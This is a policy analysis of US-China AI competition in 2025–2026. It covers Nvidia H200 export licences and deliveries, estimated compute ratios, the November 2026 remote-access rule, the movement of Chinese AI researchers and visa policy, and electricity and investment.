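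US policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China changed twice in 2025. Chinese companies had rushed to buy the chip to run DeepSeek's models before the Commerce Department blocked sales in April. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department agreed to license the H20 again, but Chinese officials told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. Nvidia sold none after the reversal and stopped making the chip, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

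That autumn Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China a cut-down chip from its newest generation, Blackwell. On December 8 he approved the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect in January. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reported. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and may ship China no more than half the volume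 it has shipped to customers in the United States.

The U.S. government collects 25% of the price as an import fee. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress may want to examine whether the government has the authority to collect this fee.

By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million Nvidia H200 chips. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and made about 250,000 more before pausing production in March to wait for Beijing's approval. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but none had received any by mid-May, which Trump said was "because they chose not to".

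### How many chips have arrived

Small numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China in the summer. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 and that a few other companies might soon get similar shipments.

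By then, Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed chips outside the mainland. For most companies that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

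The much larger figure became public on November 19, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported. BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, along with approved buyers Baidu and the carmaker BYD, although the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

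The best available figure for deliveries is therefore about 20,000, or just over 2% of the number licensed. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips added about 1% to the 2.02 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. More may have arrived since August, but Nvidia does not seem to expect a surge. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

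Smuggling has probably brought China about 30 times as many chips as the H200s known to have been delivered legally. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China, it could not account for about 50,000 processors, more than twice the known legal deliveries of H200s. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive who pressed for the H200 sales, had stepped down by November, and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company for now.

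### How sales change the ratio

IFP built a model to estimate what large sales would do. It first appeared in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) and compares the new compute each country would get in 2026. IFP assumed that American chip companies would produce 26.1 million H100-equivalents that year and that three-quarters would go to the United States. Chinese companies would make about 0.63 million of their own. If sales to China do not reduce the American supply, then

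ratio = (0.75 × 26.1 million) ÷ (0.63 million + chips sold or smuggled to China).

In IFP's scenario with no sales and no smuggling, the United States gets 31 times as much new compute as China. If smugglers take 4% of American output, about the share IFP estimated for 2024, the ratio falls to 11.7.

The table puts this year's actual numbers into the same formula, counting every chip as an H200.

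| Chips sold to China | Ratio without smuggling | Ratio with smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 11.7 |
| 20,000 (known deliveries) | 30 | 11.5 |
| 879,868 (licensed) | 13 | 7.7 |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The chips delivered so far have made almost no difference to the American advantage in new compute. If Chinese companies received every chip that Washington has licensed, that advantage would shrink by a third with smuggling and by more than half without it. The United States would still get several times as much new compute as China.

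IFP's December report on the H200 uses a more complicated version of the model. For training, an H200 gives about 70% as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's B300, a top Blackwell chip. That falls to 20% if developers learn to train models in 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise and which the H200 does not support. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwells, with up to $15 billion in state aid, and would keep smuggling some Blackwells. In the milder scenarios, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Other scenarios raise this to 45%, because some makers of chipmaking equipment earned well over 40% of their revenue from Chinese stockpiling in 2024. In the most extreme scenarios, every American chip company sells to China.

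In this version, the American advantage without sales or smuggling is 21 to one in 8-bit arithmetic and 49 to one in 4-bit. Unrestricted H200 sales cut it to between 1.3 and 4.0 to one in 8-bit and between 2.1 and 6.7 to one in 4-bit.

Sales have never been unrestricted, so these are estimates of what Washington could have given away, not what it did. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) later calculated that the January rule's volume cap would allow about 817,000 to one million chips. The licensed total falls within that range. If most of those licences were for H200s, BIS approved nearly as many chips as its rule allowed.

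IFP also expected Beijing's restrictions on American chips to be brief or limited, because Chinese companies badly needed the compute. They did need it, but Beijing still kept the H200 out for half a year and then let in only small numbers. Chinese chipmakers have also done better than IFP assumed in its model. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, though its forecast for Nvidia is also higher than IFP's.

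Soon after Trump's announcement, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the number of chips sold mattered far more than which chip it was. A couple of hundred thousand H200s would help the companies that got them but leave the United States far ahead, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented. Several million could upend the race. Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected sales to trickle out slowly, as they had to the Gulf states. Trump promised those states millions of chips in May 2025, but six months later the Commerce Department had approved 35,000.

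Few chips were sold to China, but mainly because Beijing held back sales. BIS had licensed several times as many chips as Phillips-Robins thought safe.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of the sales hope that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will stay with Nvidia's software, leaving Huawei with fewer customers and less money to improve. Chinese officials seem to expect the same effect, which gives them a reason to refuse the chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in *Ball game's over*, writes that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and weaken the incentive to write software for them.

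Brookings compares this with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s China kept both out of domestic payments and accepted worse service while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. Mastercard did not process a domestic transaction there until 2024. Beijing had another reason for caution with the H20, because Washington had approved it, banned it and approved it again within a few years.

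ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes an opposing "buy" camp in China, which argues that Chinese AI will fall well behind without the best foreign chips. Beijing's decision to admit about 20,000 chips and keep most of the rest outside the mainland looks like a compromise between the two camps. It gives ByteDance and Tencent some relief without letting them build their plans around Nvidia.

This is a serious problem for the dependence argument. Sales can hold Huawei back only if they are large, and Beijing can limit them. The plan would work only if Chinese officials failed to see its purpose, which American officials have stated publicly.

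The claim that sales take customers from Huawei is weaker still. Huawei cannot make enough chips for the customers it already has. IFP pointed this out in 2025, and Huawei's decision this September to shelve worldwide sales confirmed it. Beijing can also require state bodies and critical industries to buy Chinese chips. An extra Nvidia chip in China is therefore likely to add to the country's compute rather than replace a Huawei chip.

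Supporters of chip sales could answer that Huawei needs expert users more than it needs sales. When a developer like DeepSeek works with Huawei's chips, it finds and helps fix faults in the software, and it would have less reason to do this if it had plenty of Nvidia chips. IFP concedes that this is plausible, but replies that Beijing pushed DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips even though DeepSeek already had Nvidia's, so selling more would not prevent such work. That reply is persuasive, particularly since DeepSeek later optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips.

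### Does Nvidia need the money?

Nvidia's supporters also argue that Chinese sales would pay for research and so keep American chips ahead. At the reported price of $27,000 each, all the licensed chips would bring in about $24 billion, and the government would take $6 billion of that.

A shortage of money is not limiting Nvidia's research. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, twice as much as a year earlier. Its operating expenses, which include research, came to $9.2 billion. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than it would have earned by selling every chip licensed for China.

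The Chinese market could matter more in the long run if demand elsewhere falls or if Chinese chipmakers use their home market to become global competitors. Brookings' authors worry about the second possibility. But Beijing has already reserved most of that market for its own companies, and *Ball game's over* concludes that American chipmakers have no prospect of regaining their old position there.

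### Do sales take chips from American buyers?

Critics say that Nvidia's sales to China necessarily leave fewer chips for American buyers. IFP's March report found that this depends on whether the chips come from existing stock or new production.

Few American customers were buying new H200s by the end of 2025, because they wanted Blackwells. Recorded combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Selling China the 700,000 H200s Nvidia had in stock would therefore take few chips away from American buyers. Some might still have bought them at a lower price, since the hourly rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025.

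Making new H200s for China could delay chips for the United States, because TSMC's most advanced factories, its packaging lines and the memory makers all had more orders than they could fill. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same kind, so making 100,000 new H200s could delay as many as 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic as an H200, the United States would lose up to 1.7 units of compute for every unit China gained.

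By making 250,000 H200s early this year, Nvidia may thus have deprived American customers of up to 425,000 H100-equivalents. This is only about 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. But few of those H200s can have reached China, so the United States may have lost the compute without China gaining much of it. The January rule was supposed to prevent such diversion, but IFP noted that BIS had published no method for detecting it.

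### Is compute what holds China back?

The case against selling depends above all on whether compute is the main limit on Chinese AI, and the orders for two million H200s are good evidence that it is. *Ball game's over*, which opposes tighter controls, also accepts that a shortage of compute keeps Chinese models months behind the American frontier. It argues that a gap of a few months matters little, since most businesses can do what they need with a slightly weaker model.

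With enough H200s, Chinese developers could make up for the chips' age. IFP estimated that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, which belong to the newer Blackwell generation. For many kinds of inference the two would cost about the same, although Blackwells could be up to five times as cost-effective for the work that suits them best. However, the H200s are losing value before they reach China, so the same licences would be worth less to it in 2027. IFP expected developers to keep using Hopper chips, such as the H200, for frontier training through 2026, and Nvidia is already shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

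*Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, argues that even small sales are a serious risk. This is hard to defend for the overall ratio of compute, which 20,000 chips hardly change. But small sales might be a serious risk if the chips reached an army or intelligence agency, which could do a great deal with a few thousand good ones. Phillips-Robins thinks the United States would struggle to stop chips changing hands inside China.

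The sales may also weaken allies' support for restricting China, however many chips are delivered. For years Washington has asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business for common security. Phillips-Robins warned that they would be less willing to do so once the United States was selling China advanced chips itself. China's future chip output depends heavily on foreign chipmaking equipment, especially from the Dutch company ASML, so a weaker Dutch commitment could eventually matter more than the H200s.

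### If superintelligence is far away

The best-developed case for loosening the controls depends on how fast AI will progress. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) takes up a question from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman about whether AI will speed up towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is close, delaying China by a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage, and the strictest controls make sense. If progress is levelling off, a delay gains little, and the controls mostly shut American companies out of a huge market and leave it to Chinese ones.

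A Brookings paper argued in February that AI progress was levelling off. It said that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that the leading models were becoming hard to tell apart.

The plateau that Brookings described did not happen. Progress has sped up since then, as the autumn's scores on Epoch AI's index show. The leading models did not become interchangeable either, and CAISI's tests that spring found a wide gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview also made a lead of a few months useful for security well before superintelligence.

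Fast progress does not show that superintelligence is near, and Brookings could be right that it is not. But Brookings inferred this from the plateau, so it would now need another reason. It also considers only superintelligence or a plateau, which leaves out the case that best fits 2026, in which AI improves quickly, its military and economic uses grow, and nobody knows where it will stop. In that case a compute lead is worth having even if it never becomes permanent.

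Loosening chip export controls would have gained little even during a plateau, because the main expected benefit was American sales in China, which Beijing did not allow on any significant scale. Brookings published *Ball game's over* four months after it made the case for loosening.

### The November rule

In late 2025 and 2026, Washington was loosening export controls by licensing H200 sales to China, while Congress was growing more interested in restricting remote access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* said in February 2026 that this combination sent "mixed signals" about American aims.

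The tighter control took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. The announcement describes the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips. The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, and BIS is collecting comments until January 19.

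Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. This covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies as well. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so

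12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The threshold is tiny by the standards of AI data centres. ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad at the end of 2025 is more than a thousand times as large. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a job among several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. A change of use also requires a licence, so an operator cannot buy chips for other customers and quietly rent them to a Chinese company later. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

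The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, but for those five countries the administration has brought back part of what it rejected in 2025.

*Ball game's over*, written before the rule came out, opposed such controls on other countries. It called the reported evasion marginal and warned that more restrictions would cut American companies off from foreign buyers. That warning is reasonable, since a customer in Brazil or Thailand now faces paperwork that a Chinese supplier would not require. But rented chips are not marginal if they make up a quarter to a third of the compute available to Chinese companies.

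Some members of Congress want firmer limits on direct sales. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress oversight of advanced chip sales to adversaries, like the oversight it has had over arms sales since 1976. Roll Call (2026) reported that his committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January despite White House opposition. An amendment Mast submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would cover any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H200's. The proposed Chip Security Act targets smuggling. Bills that do not pass by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

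The November rule counts against the claim that Washington has deliberately given up its lead. Renting was China's largest legal source of foreign compute, and the administration restricted it at some cost to American cloud companies and their suppliers. The rule better supports the milder criticism that the administration has been slow and inconsistent. It dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025 with no replacement ready, and Chinese companies had a year and a half to rent chips in countries that the new rule covers.

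The rule also leaves the H200 licences in place. If Beijing changed its mind, Chinese companies could receive hundreds of thousands of chips unless Washington revoked its approval, which it can do at any time. If BIS approves most of the applications due by February, Chinese developers will also keep access to the chips they rent.

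## Where AI researchers come from and where they work

Critics accuse Washington of giving away its advantage in chips and also the foreign researchers, many of them Chinese, who work for American companies and universities. On Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith wrote in 2026 that the Trump administration could squander the American lead by pushing Chinese AI talent out of the country. So far, most of the leading Chinese researchers who were already in the United States seem to have stayed. The country's net gain of AI researchers from abroad has shrunk a great deal, but much of that decline came before 2025, and a shortage of new students would take years to affect frontier models.

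### What the counts measure

"Chinese talent" can refer to where researchers come from, where they trained or where they work. Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. He counts as Chinese by origin and workplace but American by doctoral training.

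Public records seldom give a researcher's birthplace, so studies often use the country of their first degree instead. Some studies count people as top researchers if they have a paper at a selective conference, then look up their careers. They often use NeurIPS, perhaps the leading AI conference, which accepts about a fifth of the papers it receives. Other studies reconstruct careers from databases such as OpenAlex, which records the institutions that authors list on their papers.

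Both methods miss people who do not publish. AI companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), even though their share of notable new models kept growing. Missing these people probably makes the United States look weaker than it is, because its leading developers keep their best models closed, while China's DeepSeek names hundreds of authors on its papers.

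### Most of those who came have stayed

The best-known count is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS 2019 and traced their 675 authors, then repeated the study for 2022. The table combines figures from two accounts of this work, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

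| Share of all authors in the sample | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half |
| At American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from China, now at American institutions | 16% | 16% |

The last row is a calculation. In 2019, 27% of the authors at American institutions had first degrees from China, and 27% of 59% is 16%. In 2022 the proportion was 38%, and 38% of 42% is again 16%.

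Chinese researchers in America made up the same share of the world's top authors in 2019 and 2022, although the overall American share fell by 17 percentage points. But China was producing many more top researchers by 2022, and most of the additional ones were not in the United States. The share of top authors with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions fell from 56% in 2019 to about a third in 2022.

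Sheehan, who had worked on the original tracker, and Zhuang then followed up on the 100 authors in the 2019 sample who had undergraduate degrees from China and were at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

That is a loss of about 2.3% a year. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be between 79% and 92%, so it may not have changed from earlier years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later.

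Sheehan and Zhuang classified employers by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's lab in Beijing would count as having stayed. Their data end in 2025, too early to show much of the effect of the second Trump administration's policies. The ten who left for China were also unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Yang was one of the ten, and in July 2026 his company's Kimi K3 was only four to five months behind the best American models.

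### What DeepSeek's authors can show

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. It traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of these, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at American institutions, most for just one year, and most of the 49 had ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston called this a "one-way knowledge transfer" and concluded that America was failing to keep the people it trained.

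Their sample cannot support that conclusion because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's models. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in the United States, and 900 stayed while 100 went home to join DeepSeek, a study of DeepSeek would find that everyone with American training had returned, although only one in ten had. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers who were in America, which is the right way to measure how many leave.

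Some of the career histories also look wrong, with American institutions that include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. OpenAlex has probably confused some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name. Mistakes like this usually add foreign affiliations to careers that had none, so the share of authors who never left China may well be higher than the study's 55%.

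The same errors therefore strengthen Zegart and Johnston's other finding, that China can train frontier researchers by itself. In a June update for the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford, they extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they knew, 53.5% had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. American visa policy has little direct effect on researchers who never applied to come to the United States. The median number of citations per author had risen from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers.

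### Fewer new arrivals

*Research and Development*, Stanford HAI's summary of a chapter of the AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone.

The chapter measures the net gain in researchers, which is the number who arrive minus the number who leave. This can fall sharply even when arrivals hardly change. If 1,000 researchers arrive in a year and 675 leave, the country gains 325. If 950 arrive the next year and 924 leave, it gains 26. The net gain falls by 92%, while arrivals fall by only 5%.

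The real net gain peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and had fallen to 26.0 by 2025. These figures are 12-month rolling averages, probably of people per month, which would mean a drop from about 3,900 a year to about 310. The United States still had 220,520 of the AI authors and inventors in the data, more than four times as many as India, the next country on the list.

Trump's policies can explain only part of this. A fall of 80% in the last year implies a net gain of about 130 in 2024, so roughly two-thirds of the decline since 2022 happened before Trump returned to office. The figure for 2025 may also be too low. Zeki, the company that supplied the data, finds people through their papers, datasets and models, and someone who has just changed countries may not have published from the new one yet. Zeki's data also leave out talent in China, so they are a poor guide to how many Chinese researchers are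 coming to the United States or going home.

### The H-1B fee

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for a few years, and technology companies use it heavily to recruit from India and China. In September 2025 Trump ordered a fee of $100,000 for many new H-1B visas, which had cost between $2,000 and $5,000.

Federal judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is legal. A court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, according to The National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026). In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported. Sorokin called the fee a tax that Congress had never authorised. In July an appeals court in Boston refused to reinstate the fee while the government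 appeals, and the law firm Fredrikson does not expect that court's final decision until 2027. Trump has extended the order imposing the fee to September 2027. The government cannot collect the fee for now, but it could start again if it wins its appeal.

Even when the fee was in force, it probably kept out few leading AI researchers. According to Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), it did not apply to renewals or to foreigners already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs. A Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford could have joined OpenAI without the company paying the fee. The $100,000 would be a minor cost to a large AI company hiring a researcher directly from abroad, but a serious one to a start-up or a university laboratory.

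Some employers have responded to the wider changes in visa processing by hiring abroad. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India. Its staff there work for an American company, but they do not add to the talent available to start-ups and universities in the United States.

The White House's reasons for the fee have little to do with China. A spokeswoman, Taylor Rogers, defended it as within the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners, according to IANS's *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee* (2026). The administration also says the fee is needed to stop abuse of the programme. Critics of H-1B visas have long complained that companies use them to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. A high fee does target that practice, since it deters employers seeking cheap labour much more than those seeking rare specialists.

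### Students and research grants

Limits on students could do more damage than the fee, because many foreign researchers enter the American workforce through graduate school. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, writes in *America's Coming Brain Drain* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that international students earn 64% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences. More than three-quarters of those from China intend to stay.

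Reif complained in May 2025 that the government was detaining some international students and revoking visas, sometimes without explanation. Chinese students had been under pressure since 2018, as the first Trump administration restricted their visas and discussed banning them altogether. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays that left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees, and report that some Chinese researchers had their phones and computers searched at the border. These pressures may help explain why America's share of top Chinese researchers had fallen by 2022, although Covid travel restrictions and better opportunities in China probably contributed too.

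Cuts to federal research funding would take longer to have an effect. Trump's proposed 2026 budget would have cut funding for the National Science Foundation, which supports non-medical academic research, by 57%. Congress sets the actual budget, but the foundation had already halved the number of graduate fellowships it offered, and universities were admitting fewer graduate students. The administration also tried to cap what several agencies pay towards universities' overheads at 15% of a grant, but courts had blocked the cap when Reif was writing.

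Frontier developers pay for their own research, so a smaller federal research budget would hardly affect them at first. The effect would come later, if universities trained fewer of the people these companies want to hire.

Reif also cites a *Nature* poll in which three-quarters of the American researchers who responded said they were considering leaving the country. This is weak evidence of an exodus, because unhappy researchers are more likely to respond and many people who consider emigrating never go. By Zeki's count, the United States still gained more AI researchers than it lost that year.

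### Research security

The argument for keeping some Chinese researchers out is that they take home knowledge that export controls cannot recover. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a survey of people with American training or experience who now lead AI work in China. Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, worked for Microsoft Research Asia and Facebook. Tian Qi, a chief scientist at Huawei, also worked as a technologist at Microsoft.

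Theft is another risk. American prosecutors have charged a number of Chinese researchers in high-profile cases, but Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of these cases collapsed on further investigation. The failed cases don't rule out espionage, but they show that the government often suspected the wrong people, which does harm too. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

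Sheehan and Zhuang's figures suggest that shutting out Chinese students as a group would do the United States more harm than good. The country would have lost 87 top researchers in order to deny American training to ten who went to China. Those ten might well have succeeded without it, as many of DeepSeek's researchers did. A Hoover Institution summary of the DeepSeek study warns that visa restrictions could even speed up China's efforts to train its own researchers.

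One person like Yang Zhilin may matter more to the balance between the two countries than dozens of professors, which is an argument for restrictions, but officials would have had to recognise his potential when he was a student. Time spent in America doesn't reliably predict who will stay. Most of the 13 DeepSeek authors in the Hoover update who had spent at least five years there had returned to China, though a sample of DeepSeek authors would be skewed towards people who had returned. Checking individuals who want to work on sensitive projects is easier to justify than a general ban. *The Weakest Link*, from ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, recommends case-by-case vetting instead of sweeping security holds on Chinese scientists.

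### Why researchers still choose America

American companies can offer researchers a great deal to offset hostile policies. ARI describes Chinese recruitment packages with signing bonuses of more than $400,000, plus housing, but says American companies have allegedly offered the most sought-after researchers up to $100 million. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says Chinese researchers also come for the much larger supply of compute and the chance to work with other talented people. He thinks the heads of Chinese AI companies also have to worry about the state turning on them, as it did on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

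Even so, China has become more attractive to Chinese AI researchers. Five or ten years ago, few places in the country offered frontier work. Researchers can now do it at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot without moving across the world or working in a second language. Working in China will probably become more appealing if Chinese models keep improving, regardless of US visa policy.

### How soon a loss would show

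If many experienced researchers left American companies, the effects could appear within one or two model generations. Small groups can also matter a great deal. For example, only 31 people co-authored all seven DeepSeek papers.

Losing students would take much longer to matter. Someone who decided against starting a five-year doctorate in America in autumn 2025 would have joined a company in about 2030. The delay can be even longer for founders, as Yang released Kimi K3 eleven years after his first degree. The strength of American models in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence of whether recent visa and research policies have done harm.

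If no more Chinese researchers came to the United States, the number working there would shrink slowly. With departures at the current rate of 2.3% a year, 89% would remain after five years. The greater loss would be the researchers who never arrived, because the field is still growing and China trains more potential recruits than the United States. ARI cites a projection that China would produce 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States.

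AI may change how much the supply of AI talent matters by 2030. ARI points out that as AI takes over more software engineering, companies may need fewer junior engineers, while the rarest talent becomes more valuable. American developers might then manage with fewer graduates, but losing a single exceptional researcher to a Chinese rival would hurt them more.

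## Electricity, money, supply chains and rules at home

Chips and researchers are of little use without electricity, money and a steady supply of parts. China builds power stations much faster than the United States, but American companies invest far more in AI and earn far more from it than Chinese companies do. Each country also depends on supplies that the other can cut off or disrupt. Critics and industry both accuse Washington of adding obstacles, but they disagree about which ones matter.

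### Electricity

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. According to Chan, China added more than 540 gigawatts in 2025 alone, about 80% of it solar and wind. Solar panels and wind turbines produce much less than their full capacity on average, but they also make up much of what the United States has added.

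A million current AI chips would need about two gigawatts. Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, including the other processors and the network equipment in the rack, so

130 kW ÷ 72 ≈ 1.8 kW per chip

1.8 kW × 1,000,000 = 1.8 GW.

Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps a fifth, bringing the total to about 2.2 gigawatts. That is 1% of what the United States has added since 2020 and 0.1% of what China has.

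If three-quarters of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 go to the United States, they will need nearly 10 gigawatts of power. The country has added a little over 30 gigawatts of capacity a year since 2020, and homes, factories and electric cars need some of that too.

Official projections may be too low. The International Energy Agency, which Chan cites, expected American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 49 gigawatts. ARI gives 184 to 231 terawatt-hours for 2024, an average of 21 to 26 gigawatts. The increase over six years would be less than 30 gigawatts, and three years of Nvidia chips at the 2026 rate could use all of it.

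American power companies could probably generate that much, but getting it to a single site quickly is harder. A large data centre may need a gigawatt in one place, and the grid operator has to check whether its lines can carry the load before connecting it. Chan calls for faster permits, more resources to process connection requests and more transformers and high-voltage equipment, all of which are in short supply.

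China's supply of chips limits its AI computing long before its supply of electricity does. The equipment at Huawei's Horinger data centre needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, more than twice as much as Nvidia's Blackwell racks, which need less than 0.9. But China has enough electricity to make up for this. Huawei's entire output of AI chips for 2026 would need only about 2 gigawatts. Matching all the AI compute installed in the United States at the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts at Horinger's rate. The power plants China added in 2025 would supply over 100 gigawatts even if they ran at a fifth of their capacity.

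Li Cheng, a scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that China's strengths in energy and industry could erode the American lead (Chow, 2026, *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’*). To do that, China would need many more chips. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it would have almost every other advantage once it solved its compute shortage. He has changed his mind, partly because the compute gap keeps widening. He expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

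To speed up data centre construction, the administration's AI Action Plan directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land that already has access to power. Discouraging solar farms would work against the plan, because they are among the quickest power plants to build. China is building renewable energy while America concentrates on AI. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter in 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell warned that the United States could be in real trouble if AGI proved a disappointment and the administration had done all it could to suppress renewables.

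### Investment and debt

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than four times what Chinese companies are expected to invest in AI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts the Chinese total at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), double the 2025 figure, and forecasts $193 billion for 2027. Investment in American data centres will be about $800 billion this year, nearly six times the Chinese total, so the gap in spending is close to the gap in compute.

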